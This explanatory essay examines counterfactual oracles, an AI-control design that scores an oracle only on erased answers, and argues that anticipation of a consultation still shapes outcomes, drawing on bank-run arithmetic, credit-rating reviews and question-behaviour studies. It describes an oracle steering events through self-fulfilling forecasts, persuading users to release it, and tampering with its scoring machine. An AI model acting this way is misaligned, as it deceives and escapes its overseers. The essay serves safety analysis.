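# Anticipation of an oracle's answer: the influence that remains when the answer is erased

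## Oracles, self-fulfilling predictions and what erasing an answer does

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that acts on the world only by answering questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, studied oracles as a way to control a system more intelligent than people. They judged that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how one might train a version of an oracle to forecast events, including the effects of its own published forecasts, without giving it a stake in the outcome.

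An oracle is dangerous partly because people question it in order to act on its answers. An answer therefore becomes a cause of what happens next, sometimes of the event that the question was about. One proposed remedy is to score the oracle for accuracy only on answers that nobody ever reads, which removes the influence of their content. But people may still know that somebody has asked, put off decisions while they wait for the answer, and act on guesses about what it would have been. Here, anticipation means everything people do because they know or expect that somebody has sought an answer, whatever the answer is.

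### How a forecast comes true by being believed

Suppose a banking supervisor asks an oracle whether a bank will fail within a month. The bank is solvent, but like most banks it has lent out much of its deposits and could not repay everyone at once. The oracle answers that the bank will probably fail. The answer becomes public, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails.

Merton (1948) named this pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, using a story about such a run. The fictitious Last National Bank is flourishing in 1932 but fails within days because enough depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent. Merton contrasts the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit is unaffected by predictions. A forecast about people can also prevent what it predicts. If the supervisor reads that the bank will fail and arranges an emergency loan, the bank may survive. Merton's story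 is important for erasure because no expert in it issues a forecast, and the depositors' belief, whatever its source, is enough to make the bank fail.

Biggs (2009), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, favors a narrower definition that requires at least some of the people involved not to see that their own belief produced the result. A bank run would not qualify if all the depositors knew that the run itself would make the bank fail and joined it to avoid being last in the queue. The broader definition is the useful one for oracles, because the answer comes true whether or not people see that their belief produced the result.

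Suppose the supervisor's bank fails with probability 2% if depositors stay calm and 99% if they run. They stay calm if the published probability of failure is below 30%, and run if it is higher. The oracle would then be correct whether it answered "2%" or "99%". Each answer is self-consistent, or a fixed point, because it comes true given how people respond to it. Heitzig (2026) recounts in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* that economists established in the 1950s that correct public predictions of this sort can exist. Heitzig's concern is that there are usually several of them, and choosing among them is already a way of acting on the world.

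An oracle that maximises its score would choose the self-fulfilling answer that scores best. Suppose its penalty is the squared difference between its answer and the outcome, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. When the answer matches the true probability p, the expected penalty is p(1 − p), which is 0.0196 for the calm bank (p = 0.02) and 0.0099 for the ruined one (p = 0.99). So an oracle that takes account of its own effect on depositors does better by announcing 99% and causing a sound bank to fail, even if nothing in its design is hostile. Choosing an answer partly for its effect on events is called steering. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes the same incentive to make the world predictable, and warns that the most predictable worlds may be very bad for people.

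Ideally, a predictor would be consequence-blind, meaning that it ignores any link between its answer and the world it predicts. Ordinary supervised learning comes close. The system learns from examples labelled independently of its output, and Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, note that after deployment it keeps acting as if its answers had no effect on the labels, whether or not they do. Problems arise when the labels come from a world that has already reacted to the answer, as when a stock-price forecaster keeps learning from prices its own forecasts have moved. Erasing the answer is a way to make the labels independent of it again.

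### The counterfactual oracle

The design comes from Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, which they revised in 2018. They assume the worst about the oracle: that it is arbitrarily intelligent, that it maximises reward, and that at least one of its possible outputs would get its users to let it out. Switching such a machine off before anybody reads its answer would be safe but useless, since a machine that earns nothing for true answers has no reason to give them. Their counterfactual oracle earns its reward on a small random share of questions. Applied to the bank, it runs like this:

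1. The supervisor asks about a quantity F, specified so exactly that a machine can later look up its value. Here F is 1 if the bank closes within thirty days and 0 if it stays open.
2. The oracle produces an answer o.
3. A random draw decides whether the event E, erasure, occurs. It does so rarely.
4. If E occurs, no person ever reads o. An automated system stores it, waits out the month, records what happened to the bank, and pays the oracle a reward S(F, o) that depends on how close o was.
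5. If E does not occur, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read o.

In symbols, the reward is R = I_E · S(F, o), where I_E is 1 if the answer is erased and 0 otherwise. In step 5, the oracle's episode ends before anyone reads the answer, so nothing readers do afterwards, including setting the oracle free, can bring it any reward. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, describe the two branches as a "read mode" and a "reward mode" chosen by a biased coin. In read mode the answer can change the world but the reward is fixed at zero, while in reward mode the oracle is rewarded for accuracy but nobody sees the answer.

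The function S has to make truthful answers pay best. Armstrong and O'Rourke use a proper scoring rule, which is a rule whose expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F. Any strictly convex, differentiable function g supplies one:

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) · g′(o)

This is because the expected score, when F has mean m, is g(o) + (m − o) · g′(o), the height at m of the tangent to g at o. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangents except where they touch, so this height is below g(m) unless o = m. With g(o) = o², the score is minus the squared error, −(F − o)², plus F², which an unread answer cannot affect.

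Now bring back the factor I_E. The expected reward for giving the answer o is the probability of erasure times the expected score in erased episodes. As long as the draw takes no notice of the answer, that probability is a constant. It makes the reward smaller without moving the best answer, so erasures can be rare, though the oracle then has fewer episodes to learn from. The remaining step is the one that carries the design. In an erased episode nobody reads o, so o cannot change F. Armstrong and O'Rourke write this as

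E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) for every o,

where the E in front of a bracket means "expected value" and the E inside it is the erasure event. The oracle then maximises its reward by answering o = E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

In the bank example, this removes the oracle's incentive to give the ruinous forecast. If the oracle answers 99% and the answer is erased, no run starts, the bank has a 2% chance of failing, and the expected penalty is about 0.96. Answering 2% gives an expected penalty of 0.0196. That is the only best answer, and depositors' reactions to the published figure no longer affect the score.

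The automated system can always score a forecast about the bank, because the bank fails or survives whether or not anyone reads the forecast. Some other questions have no outcome to score unless someone acts. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that if a doctor asks whether a treatment will work, the answer is informative only if someone tests the treatment in the erased episodes.

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, translates the scheme into ordinary machine-learning terms. Erasure means that the current episode has been selected for training. The selection happens after the system answers, and the system must be unable to predict it, so that it cannot behave differently in training than when its answer is read. Wei Dai also lists problems that the scheme does not solve, including that training may produce a system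 that pursues something other than the score it was trained on. A commenter on the post objected that the scoring machine is a physical object that a capable oracle might try to tamper with. The answer would then reach the world through the machine that was supposed to contain it. Even if the erasure has no such leak and the oracle does maximise its score within each episode, anticipation of the answer remains.

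### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a toy economy of 26 fictional companies. If the forecast is erased, company number i earns a profit of 26 − i, so company 1 earns 25 and company 26 earns nothing. If investors and customers see the forecast, they respond to it, and the company earns 70% of the profit it would have earned under erasure plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 if the oracle publishes a forecast of 6.

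The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It took a company's identity as input, predicted that company's profit, and learned only from episodes in which its forecast was erased. Armstrong and O'Rourke found that as the number of these episodes grew, the mean squared error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones. This is because the network had learned what companies earn when nobody sees a forecast, and publishing a forecast changes what they earn.

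The size of the leftover error follows from the set-up. A fully trained oracle forecasts a company's undisturbed profit, the company then earns 1.3 times that, and the forecast falls short by 30% of the undisturbed figure. If each company comes up equally often, the mean squared error levels off at about 19, a typical miss of more than 4 on profits that run from 0 to 25. To be right after publication, a forecaster would have to predict 10.5 for the company due to earn 6, since 4.2 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. Each company has exactly one such self-consistent forecast, so the oracle never has a choice between a good future and a bad one, and a network this small could not have planned to bring either about anyway. The experiment measures how much accuracy is lost through the design.

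Heitzig thinks it is a serious objection that the answer describes a world where nobody read it. Someone who reads the answer is not in that world, and knew when asking that they wouldn't be, so the answer is about the wrong world whenever the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe. This seems right for an investor who wants to know what the company will earn. The objection has less force for the supervisor, who may want to know how the bank would fare if left alone in order to decide whether to leave it alone. But the answer serves that purpose only if "nobody read the forecast" is a fair stand-in for "left alone".

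In the toy economy it is, because an erased company's profit is 26 − i and nothing in the simulation responds to the inquiry. If news of an inquiry instead scared off a few customers and cost the company 2, the company due to earn 6 would earn 4 in erased episodes. The network would learn to forecast 4, and its error on erased forecasts would go to zero exactly as before. A perfect score in erased episodes is therefore compatible with any amount of anticipation, because the oracle learns to predict the effects of anticipation too.

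### What the independence step leaves open

The equation E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) compares erased episodes with one another. Exchange one erased answer for a different one, and the expected outcome stays where it was. A supervisor who reads the answer as the bank's chance of failure if left alone is relying on a further equation:

E(F | E) = the expected value of F for the same bank, had nobody asked.

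This equation is not part of the derivation and does not follow from it. Armstrong and O'Rourke mostly describe the answer correctly, as a forecast for a world where nobody saw the prediction. But when they warn against asking a second oracle the question after an erasure, they describe the value they want as what F would have been without either oracle's influence. That is a stronger condition, because an oracle can have influence even if nobody reads its answer.

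The bank discussed earlier would fail with probability 2% if nobody had asked about it. Word gets round that the supervisor has consulted the oracle, and the treasurers of a few large firms move their deposits elsewhere as a precaution. This raises the probability of failure to 12%, whatever the oracle answered and whether or not anyone reads it, so the independence equation holds exactly. A well-trained oracle answers 12%, which is correct for erased episodes. When the answer is not erased and the supervisor reads it, the supervisor cannot tell from the figure that ten of the twelve percentage points are the effect of the inquiry itself.

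The comparison is with "the same bank" because supervisors tend to ask about banks that already look shaky. Those banks will fail more often than banks supervisors don't ask about, even if asking does no harm. The comparison therefore has to hold the bank's condition fixed and remove only the consultation.

Heitzig's own proposal has the oracle report a set of probabilities instead of a single one. It starts from what Heitzig calls a no-information baseline, which is the expected outcome when the oracle returns an empty answer, as if it had refused to reply. This baseline also assumes that someone has asked the oracle a question.

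### Which path erasure cuts

A consultation can affect the bank by several routes, which involve the question, people's knowledge that somebody has asked it, their waiting, their guesses, the answer, its release to readers, and the outcome.

- **Question → answer → release → outcome.** The supervisor asks, the oracle computes 99%, the figure gets out, and depositors run.
- **Question → knowledge → outcome.** Depositors hear that the supervisor has asked and take the asking itself as bad news.
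- **Question → knowledge → waiting → outcome.** An investor who was about to put capital into the bank decides to hold off until the reply is in, and the bank goes without the money in the meantime.
- **Question → knowledge → guesses → outcome.** Depositors reckon that the oracle has probably forecast failure and withdraw on the strength of that.

Erasure prevents the answer from being released. The oracle still computes it, but the result goes only to the scoring machine. Influence that runs through knowledge doesn't pass through the answer, so erasing the answer leaves that influence unchanged. Wei Dai writes that the oracle's output has to stay isolated until it is time to compute the score, but that it is "perfectly fine for humans or other systems to look at the question".

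Running the oracle and announcing a consultation are separate acts, and either can happen without the other. If the supervisor runs the oracle in total secrecy, its answer can influence depositors only through its release, so erasing the answer removes all the influence. If the supervisor announces a consultation but never switches the machine on, the announcement alone can still make depositors take fright, wait and guess, even though there is no answer to erase.

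Everitt, Kumar and colleagues formalize the cut by drawing the counterfactual oracle as a twin network, a causal diagram that shows the actual situation beside a counterfactual one that differs by some stipulated change. Here the change is that no one reads the answer. The oracle's reward depends on the counterfactual state of the world and not on the actual one, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing the actual state and has no incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

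A stipulated change in a causal diagram alters only what lies downstream of it. Because the supervisor reads the oracle's answer after consulting the oracle, a change to the reading leaves the consultation in place in both halves of the twin network, including the counterfactual one. If depositors know on Monday that the supervisor has consulted the oracle, they know it in both halves, and whatever they do about it on Tuesday, before any answer is due, also happens in both.

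The diagrams are meant to show what an oracle has an incentive to control, and none of this is an error for that purpose. In the analysis by Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, an agent can control only things downstream of its own decision. People decide whether to ask a question before the oracle answers it, so within a single episode no answer can change whether the question is asked. An analyst looking for bad incentives in one episode can therefore safely leave out people's knowledge of the consultation, but the omission matters for someone who reads 12% and has to decide what to do about a bank.

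### Three kinds of dependence

Imagine that the oracle's answer about the bank lies in a sealed envelope, and that a clerk will burn the envelope unopened.

If the sheet inside read 99% instead of 2%, the bank's prospects would be the same, because nobody sees the sheet. The outcome therefore does not depend on *the particular answer*, and the independence equation means no more than that.

Suppose the envelope stays shut but comes from a different oracle, one known for predicting failures everywhere. Depositors who know this will guess that the sheet forecasts failure, and some of them will act on the guess. The outcome then depends on the *known character of the answerer*, which includes its record, its published design and anything else that lets people estimate what it would say. Let π be the oracle's way of answering, as the public understands it. Erasure guarantees that E(F | E, o,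 π) = E(F | E, π), so the expectation doesn't depend on the answer o but can still depend on π. Under Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, π is not hard to learn, because erasures are rare and people get to read nearly all of the oracle's other answers.

In the final case there is no envelope, because the supervisor never asked the oracle, and nobody thinks otherwise. If the same bank's prospects would differ from those with the envelope present, the outcome depends on *the fact of consultation*. For example, an investor might hold back capital until the reply arrives. That investor need not have any idea which answer is likely, and would wait just as long whether the oracle tended to give favorable or unfavorable answers.

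If the bank's chance of failing depends on the oracle's character, it also depends on whether the oracle is consulted. If erased answers from two oracles with different reputations would leave the bank with different chances of failing, at least one of those chances must differ from the chance it would have had if nobody had asked. The converse does not hold. In the case of the waiting investor, the consultation harms the bank, but replacing the oracle with an equally respected one with a different bent would make no difference to the bank.

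## How asking a question changes events

The bank can lose deposits when news spreads that the supervisor has consulted the oracle, even if the machine breaks down before it computes anything. Depositors may infer that the supervisor has grounds for concern, so the question acts as a signal. Or they may think no worse of the bank but start paying attention to their deposits, and some will then move money. These effects need separate treatment because a remedy that removes the signal can leave the effect of attention in place.

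### What depositors can infer

In the bank example, depositors run once the published probability of failure reaches 30%. Let them apply the same limit to their own estimate, which starts at 2%. When they hear of the question, Bayes' rule gives them a new estimate:

odds of failure after the news = odds before × P(supervisor asks | bank would fail) / P(supervisor asks | bank would survive)

"Fail" and "survive" here mean what would happen if depositors stayed calm. The starting odds are 2 to 98. An estimate of 30% corresponds to odds of 30 to 70, which are 21 times as high. So news of the question is enough to start a run if depositors believe that the supervisor is at least 21 times as likely to ask about a failing bank as about a sound one.

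Suppose the supervisor asks about half of all failing banks. If it also asks about one sound bank in twenty, the ratio is 10, depositors raise their estimate to 17%, and there is no run. If it asks about only one sound bank in a hundred, the ratio is 50, depositors raise their estimate to just over 50%, and they run. A question therefore does more damage when the supervisor rarely asks about sound banks.

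The depositors in the second case are reasoning correctly, since about half of the banks that the supervisor asks about would have failed anyway. But the other half would have survived, and the run ruins nearly all of those too. The oracle's abilities play no part in this, because depositors would draw the same conclusion if the supervisor had called in accountants.

Asking whether a bank will fail can also make failure less likely, because its owners may hear of the question, take it as a warning and put in more capital.

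### Credit-rating reviews

Credit-rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. In 1991 one of them, Moody's, began placing some ratings on a public watchlist before deciding whether to change them. A listing is a good real-world counterpart to a publicised question without an answer, because investors learn that Moody's is reconsidering a rating before it announces a decision.

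Chakravarty, Chiyachantana and Lee (2008), in *Does the Early Bird Get the Worm?*, studied Moody's reviews from January 1997 to September 2004. They measured abnormal returns, the part of a share's gain or loss that general market movements do not explain. Over the seven days centred on the announcement of a review for downgrade, the company's shares lost 6.34% on average. Actual downgrades brought an average loss of 6.28%, so investors reacted about as strongly to the news that Moody's was reconsidering a rating as to the news that it had lowered one. Reviews for upgrade brought a gain of 2.74%, compared with 0.61% for actual upgrades.

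The most telling cases are the 14.9% of reviews for downgrade after which Moody's did not lower the rating. Companies that Moody's went on to downgrade had lost 7.10% when the review began. If these averages cover the same set of reviews, the other companies must have lost about 2%, because 0.851 × 7.10 + 0.149 × 2.0 comes to 6.34, the average for all reviews. Shareholders in those companies lost money around the announcement of a question whose answer was not a downgrade. Their smaller loss suggests that investors could partly tell in advance which reviews would end badly. The evidence on this group is thin, however. Chakravarty and colleagues quote a 1986 warning by Holthausen and Leftwich that there were too few such cases for reliable inference.

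The 6.34% also overstates the effect of the reviews themselves. Chakravarty and colleagues found that shares had already lost almost a fifth of their value before a review for downgrade, and that institutional investors began selling heavily a week ahead of it. Presumably some bad news about the company prompted both the selling and the review. A seven-day window centred on the announcement starts three days before it, so it includes some of the reaction to that news.

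Results from other samples range from no effect to a clear one. Lobão, Pacheco and Campos (2018), in *Stock price effects of bank rating announcements*, studied banks in the European Union, which are closer to the supervisor's case, and found no significant abnormal returns when agencies announced reviews. Binici, Hutchison and Miao (2020) studied government ratings, using the price of insurance against default. They counted reviews and outlook changes as rating announcements, along with actual rating changes, and found that these still moved prices significantly after the global financial crisis. None of these studies measured deposits, which can leave a bank before a rating agency finishes its review.

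When a review does move prices, part of the decision's effect seems to occur at the review instead. Chiyachantana, Manitkajornkit and Taechapiroontong (2014), in *Credit watch placement and security price behavior around bond rating revisions*, found that between 1992 and 2006 shares fell less on a downgrade if a review had come first. The figures from Chakravarty and colleagues are consistent with this: downgrades that followed a review brought a loss of 4.95%, while the average for all downgrades implies a loss of about 8% for those without a prior review. If an agency announced a review and then destroyed its decision unread, shareholders would avoid only the part of the loss that follows the decision.

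A rating review carries more information than a bare question. Moody's announces the direction of the change it is considering, which is part of the answer. Rating agencies also see confidential material. A US rule that bars companies from giving nonpublic information to selected outsiders made an exception for them. Banking supervisors have similar access, so a rating review is a reasonable comparison for a supervisor's question about a bank, but it would greatly exaggerate the effect of the same question from a student.

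### What a question does to the people who hear it

If the supervisor instead chooses the bank by lot, and everybody knows this, depositors learn nothing about the bank from the question. But the treasurer of a large firm reads about the question, checks the firm's balance, and notices that most of the money exceeds the deposit insurance limit. The treasurer trusts the bank as much as before but moves half of the money. The bank's managers also remember a share issue they have been putting off and go ahead with it. Attention can improve or worsen the bank's prospects without changing anyone's mind about whether the bank is sound.

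Psychologists have studied a simple form of this by asking people about their future behaviour and then observing what they do. They call the effect of asking the question-behaviour effect, or mere measurement. *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote* (Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues, 1987) describes a 1980 experiment by Sherman, who asked people whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. 49% predicted that they would. When the request came later, 31% agreed, compared with 4% of people who had made no prediction. Most of those who predicted they would agree would presumably have refused if they hadn't been asked to predict. The predictions were too high, but making them moved the actual rate of agreement closer to the predicted one.

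Greenwald and colleagues tested the same effect on voting. On the evening before the 1984 US presidential election, they telephoned 60 students at Ohio State University and asked whether they knew where and when to vote. The callers then drew slips of paper to choose 32 of the students and asked them whether they expected to vote and why. All 32 said they would. County records showed that 86.7% of the students asked about their expectations voted, compared with 61.5% of the others. These figures exclude four students who said they had voted elsewhere. The result was fragile because the sample was so small, and Greenwald and colleagues acknowledged that it would have fallen just short of significance under a stricter version of their statistical test. Their other experiment, on registering to vote, found a difference of about ten percentage points among 62 students, which could easily have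 been chance.

In a larger study, Smith, Gerber and Orlich telephoned voters in a New England town in the two days before the presidential primary of March 2000. They asked some to predict whether they would vote, some to name the most important reason for voting, and some to do both, while a control group answered only two demographic questions. The sample was 1,160 registered voters, according to *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout in the United States*, an account of the study by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials of social policies. Turnout did not differ significantly between the groups, even among people with a middling voting record, who might be expected to be the easiest to sway.

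Several reviews then pooled the literature. They measure the effect as a standardised difference, which is the gap, in standard deviations, between people who were questioned and people who were not. If half of people would do something anyway, a difference of 0.24 means that about 61% do it after being questioned, and a difference of 0.06 means that about 53% do. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour*, found a difference of 0.24 across 116 tests. Spangenberg, Kareklas and Devezer (2016), in *A Meta-Analytic Synthesis of the Question-Behavior Effect*, found 0.28 across 104 studies. Wilding, Conner and colleagues (2016), in *The question-behaviour effect*, found 0.14 across 94 tests.

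These averages are probably too high. Small studies with large effects were over-represented, which usually means that researchers left disappointing results unpublished. When Wood and colleagues estimated the missing studies and added them back, their average fell from 0.24 to 0.15. The same correction lowered Wilding and colleagues' average from 0.14 to 0.08. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) give a plausible reason in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, a commentary on the review by Wood and colleagues. Researchers often test for the effect inside a larger study about something else, and do not mention the test if they find no effect. Rodrigues and colleagues also point out that Wood and colleagues included studies that did not assign people at random.

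*Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) covers only randomised trials on health. Across 43 trials with over 104,000 people, the effect was 0.06. It was −0.02 in the six trials with protocols registered in advance, with a margin of error that includes zero, and 0.09 in the other 37. The six deserve more weight because a registered trial is harder to leave unpublished or reinterpret afterwards. However, about two thirds of the participants in those six trials came from a single trial, in which researchers sent questions about bowel-cancer screening to roughly half of 39,538 people.

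A newer synthesis, *The mere-measurement effect of patient-reported outcomes* (Long, Huberts and colleagues, 2025), is more favorable to the effect, finding that patients who filled in questionnaires were 17% more likely to take steps such as getting a vaccination. But it covered only nine articles, not including the large screening trial, and the results varied widely. Measuring people without asking them anything seems to have even less effect. In the two field experiments of *No evidence of reactivity in accelerometry-based measurement of physical activity and sleep*, measurement did not change how people wearing motion sensors exercised or slept.

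For the typical person with a typical question, the effect of attention is close to zero. But these trials don't quite cover the depositors' case. People in the trials had to answer the question they heard, and answering may cause some of the effect, while depositors only hear that someone else has put a question to a machine. On the other hand, people in the trials acted separately, one screening appointment or one vote at a time, whereas a depositor who sees others leaving has a reason to leave too. A tiny effect on each person could become a large one at a bank that is close to the point where withdrawals prompt more withdrawals.

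### When the effect is large

How much a question signals depends mostly on the ratio in Bayes' rule. The ratio is high when the asker has private information and asks selectively, and close to 1 when anybody might have asked out of curiosity. The question also has no effect unless someone who can act on the news learns that it was asked. A few people can be enough. If four firms hold a third of the bank's deposits, only their four treasurers need to know. A supervisor might try to hide the consultation altogether, which is a different remedy from making it uninformative.

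People also act on what they think others have learned. A treasurer who knows that the question was routine may still withdraw if they expect other depositors to take it as a warning. Likewise, a depositor who knew that Merton's bank was sound would still have been wise to join the queue.

For attention, the setting seems to matter a lot. Wood and colleagues found an effect of 0.38 in laboratories and 0.17 outside them. In the review by Wilding and colleagues, questions asked face to face had an effect of 0.23, and questions sent by post had an effect of 0.06. The effect varied even more by behaviour, from 0.61 for flossing, based on three tests, to 0.06 for voting, which was not distinguishable from zero. Flossing is easy and people can do it the same evening. The same is true of moving money with a banking app, although no trial in these reviews tested that.

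Long and colleagues describe two relevant explanations, one that questions have less effect on habitual behaviour in familiar settings, and another that questions about unusual situations have more effect. If either is right, the first public consultation of an oracle about a bank would attract far more attention than the hundredth. *Temporal Stability of Repeated Self-Reported vs Device-Measured Behavior* gives this some support. Its participants wore activity monitors while researchers repeatedly prompted them to report what they had been doing, and their measured activity hardly changed during the study. But the study had no unprompted comparison group, so everyone might have become more active on the first day and stayed that way.

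### Asking about every bank, or asking at random

If only selective questions are informative, the supervisor could ask about every bank on the first of each month, or pick banks by lottery. Either way, a failing bank and a sound one are equally likely to come up, so the ratio is exactly 1 and a depositor who hears of the question should keep the estimate at 2%. This solves the signalling problem, provided depositors know the rule and believe the supervisor follows it. A lottery they haven't heard of does not help, because they will assume the supervisor had a reason for asking about that bank.

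The difficulty is that a supervisor sometimes does have a reason. Suppose it learns on the tenth of the month that a particular bank is in trouble. It can wait for the next round, which defeats the purpose of having an oracle, or it can ask now and try to pass the question off as part of the lottery. The second option works only if the lottery is large enough to hide it. Let the supervisor always ask about banks that are about to fail, and also ask about a randomly chosen share q of the sound ones, without revealing which questions are which. The ratio is then 1/q:

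- If q is below about 5%, the ratio is over 21 and the question still starts a run.
- If q is 10%, depositors raise their estimate from 2% to 17%.
- If q is 50%, they raise it to about 4%.
- If q is 100%, they learn nothing.

So a moderate amount of random questioning prevents the worst outcome, but hiding a worried supervisor's question takes much more. At 17% there is no general run, though a cautious treasurer might well move the firm's money.

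Rating agencies show how a routine can fail to hide the exceptions. They monitor every rating after they issue it, so the monitoring itself is not news. But investors react when an agency puts a company on its watchlist, because the agency does so for a reason. A supervisor that asked questions every month would have the same problem as soon as it asked an extra one. The extra question would stand out more than it would have without the routine, because everyone would know that the ordinary ones came on the first of the month.

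A question can stand out for its content as well as its timing. "Will this bank fail within thirty days?" is unremarkable if the supervisor asks it about every bank, but asking whether the bank would survive the loss of its largest depositor stands out unless that question is also on the standard list. No list can include every question that might be worth asking. In practice, asking everything therefore means asking a fixed set of questions on a fixed schedule and giving up the freedom to follow up on a worrying answer.

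Neither version removes the effect of attention, because a lottery draws attention to the banks it picks and a monthly round draws it to all of them. The trials of the question-behaviour effect chose people at random, so random selection does not remove whatever effect they found. The effect may weaken with familiarity, as it does with other routine announcements. But if some of it persists, a supervisor who asks about every bank will have a hard time noticing, because there will be no other banks to compare them with.

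## How waiting for an answer changes decisions

Even if people learn nothing about a bank from a question, they may delay their decisions because they know an answer is coming and prefer to read it first. If an investor puts capital into the bank in five weeks instead of tomorrow, the money comes too late to help the bank through the thirty days the question covers.

### When it pays to wait

A company is deciding whether to launch a project that earns 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 80 with probability 0.4. Launching today is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = 28 on average. Somebody then asks an oracle whether the project will make money. The oracle is always right, its reply is due in one period, and a random draw erases 1% of replies. Waiting one period costs the company 5 in lost sales.

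If the company waits and reads the reply, it launches only if the project will succeed, which is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60. If the draw erases the reply, the company knows no more than before and launches anyway, which is worth 28. Waiting is therefore worth

0.99 × 60 + 0.01 × 28 − 5 = 54.68

This is almost twice the value of launching today, so every company in this position waits. In an erased episode, the project starts one period later than it would have if nobody had asked the oracle.

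Suppose an official who wants to know how quickly companies invest also asks the oracle whether the project will have started by the first date. The project would have started by then if nobody had asked the oracle anything, but in the erased world it has not. A counterfactual oracle therefore answers "no" and is scored as correct. The official would be wrong to conclude from this answer that companies are reluctant to invest, because the oracle caused the delay.

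The same delay can make the erased world a better guide for the company itself. If a rival is likely to enter the market while the company waits for the answer, a late launch is less likely to succeed than an early one. The oracle forecasts the profits of a late launch, because the company launches late in erased episodes. When the company does get to read the answer, it has also waited, so it can only launch late.

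Fewer companies wait if the oracle is less reliable or if delay costs more. If the oracle is right with probability a, whether the project is good or bad, a company that launches only on a favorable forecast expects 60a − 32(1 − a), or 92a − 32. This is more than the 28 it expects from launching regardless only if a is above about 65%. Below that, a sensible company would launch even after an unfavorable forecast, so it has no reason to wait. Above it, reading the forecast adds 92a − 60, and the company has a 99% chance of reading it. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if 0.99 × (92a − 60) is more than the cost of delay. The last column of the table is calculated for many companies facing this choice, with delay costs spread evenly between 0 and 40.

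| Accuracy of the oracle | Highest delay cost at which waiting pays | Share of companies that wait |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0 | 0% |
| 70% | 4.4 | 11% |
| 80% | 13.5 | 34% |
| 90% | 22.6 | 56% |
| 100% | 31.7 | 79% |

So a more accurate oracle makes the world where its answer is erased less like the world where nobody asked. The effect actually depends on how accurate companies believe the oracle to be, but they will tend to recognize an accurate oracle as accurate.

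Erasing enough answers to stop people waiting is impractical because it would leave the oracle of little use. With a perfect oracle and a delay cost of 5, people do better by waiting until the draw erases more than 84% of answers.

### Waiting for information that changes nothing

In this calculation, nobody waits for an answer that could not change their decision. The statistician Leonard Savage made this a principle of rational choice in 1954 and called it the sure-thing principle. For example, someone who would buy a property whichever party wins the next election should buy it now, without waiting for the result. People often violate this principle.

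Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, gave students a hypothetical choice about a holiday in Hawaii. Students tended to buy the holiday if they knew they had passed an exam, and also if they knew they had failed it. If they did not yet know the result, they tended to pay to put off the decision. Tversky and Shafir argue that people look for a reason to act. A student who has passed can treat the holiday as a celebration and one who has failed as a consolation, but a student who is still waiting has neither reason.

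A close replication with 890 people recruited online supported the holiday result. The association between what people knew about the exam and what they chose was 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.22 originally. In the replication of a companion experiment about gambling, the association fell from 0.26 to 0.11, with a margin of error that included zero.

Bastardi and Shafir (1998), in *On the Pursuit and Misuse of Useless Information*, examined what people do with information they have waited for. They asked students at Princeton and Stanford to imagine that a good CD player was on sale for a week at half price, but that their amplifier had just broken. Of those who knew that the repair would cost $90, 91% chose to buy the CD player. Other students learned only that the repair would cost either $90 or nothing, and that they would find out which the next day. Almost all of them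 would presumably have bought the CD player in either case, so they should have bought it at once, but 69% waited. After learning that the repair would cost $90, most of those who had waited decided not to buy, and only 55% of the whole group ended up buying.

A question about registering for a course gave a similar but weaker result. When students knew that a less popular professor would teach it, 82% registered. When they could find out the next day whether that professor or an excellent one would teach it, 56% waited, and 71% registered in the end.

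In one variation, 92% of the students waited to find out whether a repair would cost $90 or $180, and it is hard to argue that most of them needed to know. If 70% of people would let their decision depend on whether the repair costs $90 or nothing, $90 must already be too much for them, and they should not care whether it costs $90 or $180. At most the other 30% should wait to find out.

Most of these choices were hypothetical, and the evidence from real ones is thinner. Bastardi and Shafir raffled cassette players to 45 students, and the winners had to pay for their prize. When students knew that the price was $30, 57% entered. When they were first told that it would be either $10 or $30, only 23% entered, before or after learning that it was $30. But only 32% of this second group, about seven people, waited to learn the price. A bargaining game with 133 students is better evidence. A supposed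 partner divided $10, and the student could accept the offer or veto it, which left both with nothing. Among students who saw an offer of $2 straight away, 20% vetoed it. When students first knew only that the offer was either $2 or $5, 43% kept their veto until they saw it, and 35% of the whole group vetoed the $2.

Waiting carried little or no penalty in most of these experiments, so they are a poor guide to what people do when the penalty is large. But many people who hear about a consultation can wait at least a day or two with little penalty. Some of them will wait for an oracle that is too inaccurate to be worth waiting for, or for an answer that makes no difference to them. The table therefore probably understates how many people wait when the penalty is small. Tversky and Shafir also found that people follow the sure-thing principle once they know what they would choose under each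 outcome. An investor who writes down what they would do after each possible answer may find no need to wait. This would not help with the company's project, where the answer matters.

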